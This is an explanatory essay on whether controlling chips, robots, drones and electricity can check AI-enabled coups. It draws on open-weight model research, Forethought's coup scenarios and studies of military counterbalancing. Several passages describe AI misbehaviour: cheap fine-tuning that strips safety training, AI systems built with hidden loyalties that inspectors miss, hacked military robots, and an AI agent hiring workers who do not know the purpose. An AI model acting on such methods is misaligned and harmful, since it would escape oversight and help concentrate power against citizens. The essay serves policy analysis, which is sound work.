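# Control of robots, drones, chips and electricity as a safeguard against AI-enabled seizures of power

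## What physical safeguards are meant to do when AI models are freely available

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) and political power, a physical safeguard is a limit on who controls the material things an AI system needs to run or to act. Chips and electricity let the system run. Soldiers, police, robots, drones and factories turn its decisions into physical effects, which is called actuation. The hope is that a small group trying to seize a state, or to hold one against its citizens, will still have to get weapons, machines and electricity from other people, who may refuse.

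Most AI policy starts with the software. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the usual approach model-level governance, in which the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, trains it to refuse harmful requests and protects its underlying files from theft. These measures work best while the developer controls the model, but a growing number of developers make their models freely available.

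### Why nobody can call a released model back

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot made them available for download on November 4, 2026.

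*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained weights third parties can download, run and adapt. Such a model is less open than full open-source software, because the developer may keep the training data and training methods private, but much more open than remote access, where customers send questions to the developer's computers and the developer can close their accounts.

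Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer cannot cut off their access by closing an account, and deleting the original does not stop the copies from working. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single copy runs on a relatively small amount of compute (computing power, mostly in specialized chips), which makes it extremely difficult to find the computers that host it. Hackers or insiders can also steal weights that a company meant to keep secret.

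Safety training is easy to remove. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20, using OpenAI's own paid customization service. The same attack worked on an open model. OpenAI can withdraw its service or ban the customer, but the publisher of an open model can't stop people from using copies they have already downloaded.

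Anyone who downloads a free model still needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3 trillion weights take up 1.5 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each, a common level, so running one copy takes several data-center chips working together. Smaller models need far less hardware. The research group Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

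### How far open models stand behind closed ones

The best AI models are still closed, and open models trail them by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights were released, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

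Other measures give similar figures. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that open and closed models can finish.

Open models are further behind closed ones in hacking, which matters to anyone who plans to take over other people's machines. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the strongest open model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In a joint British and American government test in July 2026, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2 percent overall, while top US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,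 study shows*.

Test scores may understate the gap between open and closed models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. However, anyone with enough chips can make up for a weaker model, within limits, by using more compute on each question, which Goemans and colleagues call inference gain. Their example is DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model that beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

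Controlling access to a model therefore still delays others from getting its capabilities, by a few months in general and about half a year in hacking. A group that plans over a year or two loses little by waiting for the free version, although a government or company opposing it may still have a newer model. Free versions seem likely to keep appearing, since Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

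### The argument in four steps

The case for physical safeguards runs as follows.

1. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse, stall or defect.
2. AI may replace many of those people, and with them the chance of refusal.
3. Software alone moves nothing. It needs machines, and the machines need parts, chips and electricity.
4. Whoever controls the machines and their supplies can therefore still refuse, even when everyone has the software.

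Few authors defend the whole of it. The pieces come from people who were working on different problems.

Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues for the first two steps in detail. Large undertakings have needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Whoever leads such an undertaking has to persuade all those people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. Leaders with an AI workforce would no longer need to do this, and Hadshar thinks a small group might then take over a government without help from anyone else. Hadshar also lists reasons this forecast may not come true, including commercial competition that keeps equally strong AI in many hands.

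Goemans and colleagues have a useful term for the third step, *embodiment gain*, which means the improvement in capability from joining an AI model to physical actuators and sensors, as when a language model serves as the "brain" of a general-purpose robot. A model that could only provide information can then also act physically. They introduce the idea to show that tests of the model alone will miss some risks, and they place it among future developments. The idea also supports the case for physical safeguards, because if some dangerous abilities arise only when somebody connects a model to hardware, the hardware's supplier has some control over whether they arise.

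Gomes argues that export controls work reasonably well on physical goods that can be traced, and much less well on software that anyone can copy. He cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which member states coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses, and which has had some success with hardware. He also cites the American attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption, which failed because encryption is code. He thinks model weights are more like encryption than like centrifuges.

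Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and Gomes also offers some evidence against it by showing that hardware can leak too. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. However, people can copy a leaked file as many times as they like, which they can't do with a smuggled chip.

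An attacker can use software to persuade people, pay them and break into computer systems. Hadshar describes one attacker who hacks a country's military AI systems and turns them on their owner, and another who talks people into ceding power. Both gain command of physical force without having to buy machines. Physical safeguards can hinder a plan only if it requires acquiring machines or keeping them running, so it matters which of the routes in the research group Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups depend on machines.

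The fourth step also has a gap. The owner of a drone factory can refuse an order only as long as nobody takes the factory by force. The owner relies for protection on courts, on police who obey them or on some rival force, and a successful coup removes all of these. Control over supplies is therefore strongest before the coup, or when the supplier is in another country.

### A chokepoint is itself a concentration of power

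A chokepoint is an input held by so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. Using one to guard against concentrated power therefore gives a great deal of power to whoever holds it, and that holder may be the actor the safeguard is meant to stop.

Sastry and colleagues write that the concentrated supply chain for AI chips helps make chips a good point of control, but they also list the centralization of power among the main risks of using chips this way. Gomes writes that controls built into hardware leave the chip industry concentrated, and that a government could use them against competitors, researchers or political opponents. Idah (2026), in *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, makes a related argument about business. Running a published model still costs money, and every firm that does so becomes another buyer of chips, so on this account publishing models shifts power to chip suppliers.

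So a chokepoint guards against concentrated power only if its control is shared, and there are two quite different ways to share it.

Under a *joint veto*, several holders must all agree before anyone can use the input. Sastry and colleagues discuss a version for chips, which would carry out certain instructions only after several parties had signed them cryptographically. They model this on the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that opens only when more than one authorized person agrees. Gomes wants the same rule for any power to slow or disable chips remotely, so that no government, company or regulator could act alone.

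Under *separate holdings*, many parties each have their own supply and none can cut off the rest. A town with its own generator, or an army with its own drone workshops, does not need a neighbor's permission to operate.

A joint veto blocks more illegitimate orders than a single holder's veto, but it also blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose three holders must all agree, and each has an even chance of refusing an illegitimate order. If they decide independently, the order goes through only one time in eight. But if each holder also blocks one legitimate request in ten, out of caution, spite or a wish to be paid, only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, of legitimate requests get through. Adding more holders strengthens both effects. The extra protection disappears if the holders are not really independent, so three companies that answer to one president count as one holder.

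Dividing hardware into separate holdings does not stop any owner from misusing its share. A faction with a third of a country's armed robots can use them as it likes, but the owners of the other two thirds may fight back. This works for dangers that a rival force can counter, but poorly for a weapon that does irreparable harm on first use. Separate holdings also leave no central control for a usurper to capture, whereas a joint veto keeps a central control and relies on the safeguards around it.

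Many proposals are unclear about whether they would make AI easier or harder to stop. "Decentralizing" chips, for example, could make AI easier to stop if five governments must all approve a large data center before it runs, or harder if fifty countries each own a data center that nobody else can turn off.

### Five questions for any physical input

Whether a given input could serve as a safeguard depends on the answers to five questions.

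1. Is the input necessary for what the would-be ruler wants to do?
2. Can others see its use, and can they deny it?
3. How many independent holders are there?
4. Does control reach the existing stock, or only new supply?
5. How long would a substitute take?

Whether someone needs a particular physical resource to seize power depends on their plan. Armed robots, for example, matter a great deal to a leader if soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd, but hardly at all if they would obey.

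The questions about denial and about holders go back to Sastry and colleagues, who attribute the appeal of compute to four properties: detectability (outsiders can notice large-scale use), excludability (someone can keep users away from it), quantifiability (people can measure and report how much there is) and a concentrated supply chain. Their paper rates compute high on all four. It rates a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability and high on concentration. Publishing the model's weights removes most of its remaining excludability.

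The fourth property, a small number of suppliers, makes an input easier to regulate because there are few firms to inspect. It could also help someone attempting a coup, who would have few people to bribe, threaten or replace. Such an input can therefore be a good point of control but a poor check on whoever controls it.

Controls can cover the stock of hardware that already exists or the flow that factories add each year. Gomes concedes that chips made before any built-in controls will keep working for years, but argues that governing new production is enough, as it was when states phased out ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. That argument is reasonable for a slow-moving danger, but controlling the flow does little to stop a coup, because people staging a coup use whatever weapons and machines are available on the day. It is a greater constraint on a regime that has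 already taken power and needs spare parts for the next ten years.

Gomes quotes Sastry and colleagues, who expect actors without advanced chips to smuggle them, rent them through the cloud or use larger numbers of less advanced ones. Cutting off supply for six months may be enough to foil a plot that depends on surprise, but it will not stop a large state with money and engineers from producing its own. It also gives that state a reason to start.

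For the number of holders there is a standard measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to judge how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three suppliers hold 60, 30 and 10 percent of a market, the HHI is the sum of the squared shares, 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Squaring gives the big suppliers extra weight, so the firm with 60 percent of the market accounts for more than three quarters of the score. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is about 2.2 here.

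The index is based on market shares and doesn't account for who controls the suppliers. If the suppliers with 60 and 10 percent are both in one country, and its government can direct them, it makes sense to calculate the index by country, which gives 70² plus 30², or 5,800. The market is considerably more concentrated by this measure than when each supplier is counted separately.

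## Which routes to power need machines

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes several ways a small group or one person could use AI to take over a state. The authors assume AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, when they wrote. It would beat the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and it could run robots that fully replace soldiers.

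Four of Forethought's routes to power use military AI. Two others are much older: the conventional coup and *backsliding*, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one by one. Mass persuasion could be a seventh, though Forethought treats it mainly as an aid to the others.

| Route | Physical input | Who could stop it by refusing | Does ownership settle who controls the machines? |
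|---|---|---|---|
| Command structure loyal to one person | Armed robots and drones already in service | Officials and lawmakers, before delivery | No. The state owns them and one leader commands them |
| Secret loyalties | The same machines | Buyers who insist on several independent AI suppliers | No. The army owns them and a hidden master commands them |
| Hacking | Other people's armed machines, and computing power for the attack | Suppliers of computing power; after a break-in, almost nobody | No, unless the owner can cut them off by hand |
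| Secret build-up of force | Factories, parts, chips and electricity | Suppliers and inspectors | Yes, unless the defenders hack them |
| Conventional coup | A few armed people and a way to reach the rest of the army | Other military units | Mostly, but a hacked advice system can mislead the owners |
| Gradual removal of checks | Data centers | Judges, civil servants, lawmakers, data-center owners | Only until the leader takes over the data centers |
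| Mass persuasion | Computing power and access to people's screens | Online platforms and the audience | Hardly, since anyone can rent computers |

### The routes through military AI

In the simplest scenario, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. The leader later orders a coup, and the robots comply. Forethought thinks this could happen for quite ordinary reasons. The head of state is often the formal commander-in-chief, so a demand for obedience sounds legitimate, and a war scare leaves little time for testing. Because the robots are already in service, limits on new chips or robots would come too late. Dividing command over the machines, which Forethought also recommends, would help more.

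A machine can also have a *secret loyalty*, meaning that it appears to serve the army while secretly obeying someone else. Forethought imagines a scenario in which Dr. Nathan Reeves runs a centralized American AI project in 2030 and has his AI workforce build obedience to himself into every later system. Army inspectors don't detect it. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House on Reeves's orders. Reeves needs a great many weapons for this, all of which the army has already bought. Buying from several suppliers might have protected the army, provided that they didn't all use the same project's AI to design their products.

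An attacker who had no part in making these machines could still take control of them by hacking. In the report's example, a president whose legislature opposes him hacks many of the army's robots at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. In the report's view, this was not possible in 2025 because armies had too few autonomous weapons. It could become possible if later weapons share the same flaws, as they might if one AI project designed most of them in a hurry. Suppose ten owners each hold a tenth of a country's armed robots, and every robot runs the same control software. The concentration index is 1,000 by owner but 10,000 by software, and an attacker who finds one flaw can reach all ten fleets. Commercial robots have also had serious security flaws, so an attacker could target them as well.

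The attacker may not need to command the machines. Forethought points out that a head of state who can only stop them from acting has still removed a force that might have intervened. A few loyal guards could then be enough. The half-year lag of open models in hacking gives defenders some time, because whoever has the newer model can look for flaws first. But if the attacker is a senior official with private access to that model, the lag helps the attacker.

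Physical safeguards work best against the secret build-up of a private army. Building one takes factories, motors, chips and electricity, and suppliers can refuse to provide them. Today it would also take many workers a long time, and somebody would notice. Forethought expects AI to remove the need for those workers. In its scenario, a company automates its research and then its physical work, raises trillions of dollars, and spends heavily on factories and general-purpose robots. When officials worried about its monopoly power move to split it up, the chief executive has the robots make swarms of tiny drones, which attack military and government leaders and then patrol the capital.

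In that story, no supplier refuses to sell to the company, because it buys only ordinary industrial goods until the last step. The authors find this more plausible than a chief executive setting out to build an army in secret from the start, and note that antitrust cases often take years. A supplier's veto therefore helps only if someone tracks what the factories could make, not just what they make now.

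Free models weaken the hacking and build-up scenarios, which depend on one group having much better AI than everyone else. Rivals who can download something nearly as good can patch their robots or build defenses. Forethought's answer is that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI does AI research. Free models do not weaken the position of a leader whose robots already obey him, because he does not need better AI than his rivals.

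### The routes without military AI

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A conventional coup takes some armed people and a way to reach the rest of the army, and other units can stop it by fighting back. In the AI-assisted version, most military personnel rely on one AI system for strategic advice. A group of officers hacks it and uses it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters then secure a few government buildings. They need some weapons, but the coup depends mainly on control of the server that runs the AI system.

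An elected leader who gradually removes the checks on his power needs hardly any weapons at first. In the report's example, a head of state puts all leading AI work under a new government agency and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to win elections by landslides, watch the population and take selected opponents to court. Then he stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, claims emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. The hardware he needs for this is the data centers that run his AI workforce. Judges, lawmakers and civil servants could refuse to cooperate, although AI can replace the civil servants. Limits on drones and robots would not hinder him until he had to face crowds in the street.

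Mass persuasion needs even less. Someone has to run the model, which is fairly easy once the weights are public, and get its messages to people. Platform companies can refuse to carry the messages, and people can ignore them.

### How small a force has been enough

A simple way to control military hardware is to limit how many armed robots one person may command. Past coups suggest the limit would have to be very low. Forethought cites three examples from the political scientist Erica De Bruin: about 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

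The report wrongly dates the Gabon coup to 1963. It began on the night of February 17, 1964, and Marshall's *Conflict Trends in Africa* lists it under February 18. It is also a poor example of a successful coup, because French paratroopers toppled the new government within about two days. Ruth First, a South African writer on African coups, cites Gabon as a case where outside forces reinstated a government that had already fallen.

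Both armies were small. Gabon had about 600 soldiers, so 150 men were equal to a quarter of its army, though some came from the police. Dahomey had about 800 soldiers a few years before its coup, and 60 men were less than a tenth of that number. Nobody fired a shot when the plotters took over in Gabon, and the senior officers stayed at home.

The Ghanaian figure needs the most explaining. Reporting from Accra in January 1982, Meredith and Duodu, in *People power — Mark II — for Ghana*, put the number at eight. These were former soldiers, dismissed for bad behavior, who seized three armored cars and drove around Burma Camp, a base outside the capital, calling for support. At first they got little support, and they shot dead an officer who argued with them. Hours later, word spread that the man behind the coup was Jerry Rawlings, an airman who had taken power in 1979 and then handed it to civilians.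 The men of the camp then joined, troops took the airport, army headquarters and radio station, and the government collapsed without a struggle. The president had known of the plot and its date, but according to the CIA's *Ghana*, his government had been afraid to arrest Rawlings because he was so popular.

The figure of eight or ten counts only the people who started the coup. A limit of 1,000 armed robots per person would have permitted forces several times larger than any of these three. But ten robots at Burma Camp without Rawlings would probably have achieved nothing, because the garrison could have destroyed them. A cap on numbers would not address most of what decided these cases, and it isn't clear that a few dozen machines could succeed in a country with a million soldiers.

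### Why expectations can matter more than firepower

Such lopsided victories may occur because officers join the side they expect to win. Singh develops this theory in *Seizing Power*, using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a *coordination game*, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), he says that people in the military choose sides mainly to avoid a civil war.

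His formal model is the *battle of the sexes*, a standard game for two players who want different outcomes but would each rather give way than end up on opposite sides. Suppose Colonel A prefers the coup and Colonel B prefers the government. If both back the coup, A gets 2 and B gets 1. If both back the government, A gets 1 and B gets 2. If they split and their troops fight, both get 0. Let *q* be the probability, in B's mind, that A will back the coup. B expects *q* × 1 from joining the coup and (1 − *q*) × 2 from opposing it, so B does better to join when

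*q* > 2(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 2/3.

Colonel B dislikes the coup but will join it once he is more than two-thirds sure that A will. The plotters can get him to join by raising *q*, his confidence that A will join, without changing his politics or outgunning him. The quickest way to raise it is to speak to every officer at once.

That is why plotters try to seize the radio station and announce that they are in control, usually before it is true. As Singh explains in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, the announcement can become true because commanders who believe it will support the plotters and suppress their opponents. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook.

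In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz objects to this theory because plotters have held the broadcasters and still lost. During Turkey's failed coup of 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster TRT, the channel CNN Türk and the newspaper Hürriyet. But Singh noted on WNYC Studios that President Erdoğan had appeared on CNN Türk before the soldiers shut it down, which weakens this example. Her example from Ghana in 1967 is harder to answer, because the plotters controlled the message for a time before mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. Rabinowitz also suggests that a government's popularity may come first, since it affects whether plotters have a convincing case to broadcast.

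Even with these objections, the theory fits the Ghanaian coup of 1981 well. Three armored cars had little effect for hours, and then the garrison switched sides because of a rumor about Rawlings. Guarding the channels that officers rely on for news, including any AI advice system used by the whole army, may therefore prevent more coups than counting weapons does.

### What loyal machines change

Plotters have always had to win over soldiers. Forethought expects military AI to change this, because a robot whose software obeys one person will follow orders whichever side seems likely to win. The value of *q* does not affect its behavior, and a broadcast cannot stop it from attacking. With enough of these machines, plotters could act with no human support at all.

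However, this applies only to the machines on the plotter's side. In a partly automated army, human officers command everything else and still have to decide whether to fight. They may give in sooner than before, because if everyone knows that Colonel A's robots will back the coup whatever happens, *q* is 1 and Colonel B joins.

But Colonel B may have robots too, and if these are loyal to the constitution, they won't change sides when the coup looks certain to succeed. The two automated forces would then have to fight, and the coup would become a battle, which Singh says most coups are not. The number of robots on each side would matter a great deal, so a cap on robots could decide the outcome, although it would have done little in Ghana. Fixed loyalties would also strengthen the case for separate armed forces, which De Bruin finds make coups less likely to succeed even when the soldiers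 are human.

### Persuading people and hiring them

Persuasion doesn't require robots, and AI is now very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations. In three of them, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, and the researchers paid the debaters to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. In the first experiment, the debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

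The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and a typical conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell to about 12, and the AI only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

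The last experiment tested what people would do as well as what they would say. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

The effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. A leader who wants lasting support would therefore have to keep the conversations going, and people have limited time for them. The median conversation in the first experiment took 14 minutes, so one with each of 10 million voters would take 2.3 million hours of their time. Most voters also haven't signed up for paid surveys,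 as the people in the experiments had.

A two-point effect can swing a close election, but the winner still faces courts, officials and an army. Persuasion is therefore more useful to a leader who removes checks gradually than to someone who wants to replace the whole state at once.

In a coup, the fading matters less because plotters may need to sway officers for only one night. The experiments are weak evidence about coups, though, because getting 21 pence from a stranger is much easier than getting a colonel to risk a treason charge. All the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were closed, and their developers could make them refuse to argue for a coup, but that would delay plotters only until an open model became persuasive enough.

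A plotter without robots can also hire people. An AI agent with money can offer jobs online, and the workers don't need to know who is paying them or why. If one rents a warehouse, another collects a parcel and a third installs a radio, none of them sees a reason to refuse. Hadshar's argument that leaders must persuade a large workforce is weaker when workers can't see the purpose of their work. Most people on the Manhattan Project did not know they were building a bomb.

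Hired workers are much less useful for open violence. A courier who faces armed soldiers can walk away, and a single worker who talks to the police can expose the plot. The men who started Ghana's 1981 coup had military experience, training from Libya and smuggled rifles, which are harder to get through a jobs website. Hiring can help plotters make up for a shortage of robots while they prepare, and perhaps for the first few hours, but after that they need people who will stay.

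### Holding power takes more than seizing it

The plotters in Gabon lost control of the country two days after capturing its president. A new ruler has to keep police on the streets, taxes coming in and power stations running, month after month, while opponents organize and workers may strike. Forethought expects AI workers to make strikes and civil disobedience much less effective, and thinks a ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped with the coup.

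Replacing the people who do all this takes a lot of hardware. A regime that wanted one police robot for every 500 people would need 100,000 robots in a country of 50 million. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, a cost that could fall below $1 with larger-scale production. Running the force around the clock would cost nearly $16 billion a year at the higher price and less than $1 billion at the lower one.

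A ruler who can't get robots may still hold power with human police and soldiers. Denying the robots then preserves the chance that those people will refuse orders, but many dictators have found enough people willing to obey.

An embargo works slowly if the regime already has its robots. Suppose each robot lasts five years and their ages are evenly spread. The regime then needs 20,000 replacements a year to maintain a force of 100,000. If foreign suppliers stop all deliveries, half the force will still be running two and a half years later, and by then the regime may have learned to make its own robots.

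## Dividing armed force among separate commands

Rulers who fear their generals often divide their armed forces into rival organizations, so that each can resist the others. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. In an interview with Hamilton College, where she teaches, De Bruin lists presidential guards, republican guards, militarized police and militias as the usual rivals to the army. These forces report to the ruler or to an interior ministry, outside the military chain of command, and operate close enough to the seat of government to intercept a coup. Many countries have tried counterbalancing over several decades, so it provides the best available evidence on the effects of dividing physical force.

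### Parallel armies in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) counts 55 attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, about half of them successful. Syria had three successful coups in 1949 alone. But Hafez al-Asad, who took power there in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were both still ruling when Quinlivan wrote, even though both had lost wars.

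Quinlivan attributes this to five measures, which Saudi Arabia also used. The rulers gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of their own sect. They built a second army alongside the regular one and had several security agencies watch the military and one another. They also encouraged professional skill in the regular army and funded all of these measures.

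The second army needs enough loyal troops near the capital to fight any disloyal units that arrive, but it does not have to match the first army or be able to win a civil war. It also needs heavy weapons like the first army's, so that officers considering a coup take it seriously. Iraq's party militia, the Popular Army, may have reached 650,000 members during the war with Iran, but it was lightly armed and poorly trained, and its units often collapsed when the Iranians attacked.

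A separate force's location matters as well as its size. In the 1970s Saudi planners put the regular army in new military cities near the borders and much of the National Guard in garrisons between the army and the capital. The Guard recruits from tribes that had backed the kingdom's founder. By 1998 it had eight brigades and the army nine, not counting a royal guard regiment. In Syria the regular army had nine divisions, while the Republican Guard and the special forces had one each.

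The concentration index can also be applied to armies. If every unit counts the same, dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent of about 2.0 equal-sized forces for Saudi Arabia and about 1.5 for Syria. By this measure, Asad's regime survived with its forces divided very unevenly.

A ruler who depends on a guard may be reluctant to send it away. Iraq kept its Republican Guard, then a single brigade, out of the invasion of Iran in September 1980. It sent the brigade in when the attack on the city of Khorramshahr stalled, but one unit returned to the capital to protect the regime. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, draws on authoritarian regimes between 1971 and 2011 to argue that leaders who fear a coup keep their best troops at home, which makes rebellion more likely.

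Loyal people are also scarce. Asad relied on his own religious minority, the Alawites, who made up 12 percent of Syrians. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 percent of the population, so if every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. Quinlivan estimates that keeping order by force can take as many as 20 per 1,000, as it did in Northern Ireland. Saddam's own tribe had some 22,000 people, about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population. That would include about 3,000 men of that age, and a division needs around 10,000, so he had to recruit from other tribes and keep their leaders content. A ruler with obedient robots would not have to, because the size of the guard would depend on factories and money.

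Saddam's regime eventually fell to an American-led invasion in 2003 and the Assad family's to rebels in 2024, but neither fell to its own army. Still, Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his cases can't show how often the same measures fail.

### De Bruin's study of 110 countries

De Bruin set out to include the failures. *Mapping coercive institutions* (2021) presents her dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record who supervised each force, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was deployed (*6+1 Questions*, 2021). With these details she could identify the forces that were able to stop the army. She then combined statistics with case studies of coup attempts.

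De Bruin's main finding is that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, dividing armed force among separate commands. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* describes her search for the reason in sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. One possible reason is that commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so they have trouble agreeing on a plot in secret. The other is that officers in a presidential guard expect a new ruler to disband or demote them, and the plotters cannot convincingly promise otherwise, so the guard fights the coup. De Bruin found much more evidence for the second reason. Military strength does not seem to explain her result, since it correlates only weakly with counterbalancing and with coup success.

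However, counterbalancing does not deter coup attempts. De Bruin finds that creating a new rival force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year, and she thinks the cause is resentment in the army. She found this increase for new militias and intelligence services, but no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarized police. Her case studies fit this pattern only partly. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police, and their leaders stayed in power. Ghana created a presidential guard and Mali a militia, and soldiers overthrew their presidents in 1966 and 1968, respectively.

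De Bruin concedes that causation might run the other way, with rulers creating new forces because they already sense a coup coming. Kyzym's *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* gives this reading some support, since he finds that dictators divide their forces further after a failed coup, though the effect is moderate. A country that has just had a coup attempt is more likely to have another, so the earlier failure may explain part of the link between new forces and new attempts.

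The third finding is the most worrying for anyone who wants to divide armed force. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but they are more likely to do so when the ruler has an armed counterweight. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war.

### Where other studies agree and disagree

Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, find nearly the opposite. In their data for 1975 to 1999, coup attempts become less likely as a country moves toward two equally strong military organizations, and may become more likely again beyond that point. They find no such pattern in whether coups succeed.

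Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the division of forces. Powell's earlier *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), which covers 1961 to 2000, concludes that counterbalancing works. But Jin points out in *Coup-proofing* that the result depends on which of Powell's measures one uses. The number of effective ground forces made no significant difference, while the presence of paramilitary forces reduced both coup attempts and successes.

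Research on the Middle East and North Africa gives more reason for doubt. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* finds that between 1950 and 2013 coups there became rarer and rulers lasted longer, but rulers' risk of falling to a coup stayed high throughout. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that different measures work against senior commanders than against lower-ranking combat officers. The economist Jerg Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book, writes that his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

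Newer evidence, though, supports De Bruin on whether coups succeed. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, examines 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and finds that coups are much more likely to succeed if the plotters capture the leader, and that presidential guards make capture less likely. A small separate force can therefore matter by physically protecting the leader, which would apply to robot guards as well as human ones.

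An elite force can also be the source of the danger. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes (2026) argue in *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* that American counterterrorism strategy in West Africa is raising the risk of coups. Their opening example is Benin, which had kept its army under civilian control until some of its soldiers attempted a coup on December 7, 2025.

There is fairly good evidence that dividing armed forces makes coups fail, but only poor evidence that it prevents attempts. Making coups fail matters more for a safeguard against seizures of power, but a coup that fails after weeks of fighting between two armies can still kill many people.

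### Why democracies rely on other checks

Rival armies protect whoever commands them. A guard that reports to the president can stop the army from removing the president, but it will not stop the president from canceling an election, and it may help the president do it. De Bruin says that her book is about traditional military coups, not leaders who seize extra power from within, and that it focuses on countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States. Her results are therefore a poor guide to an elected leader who removes the checks on his power.

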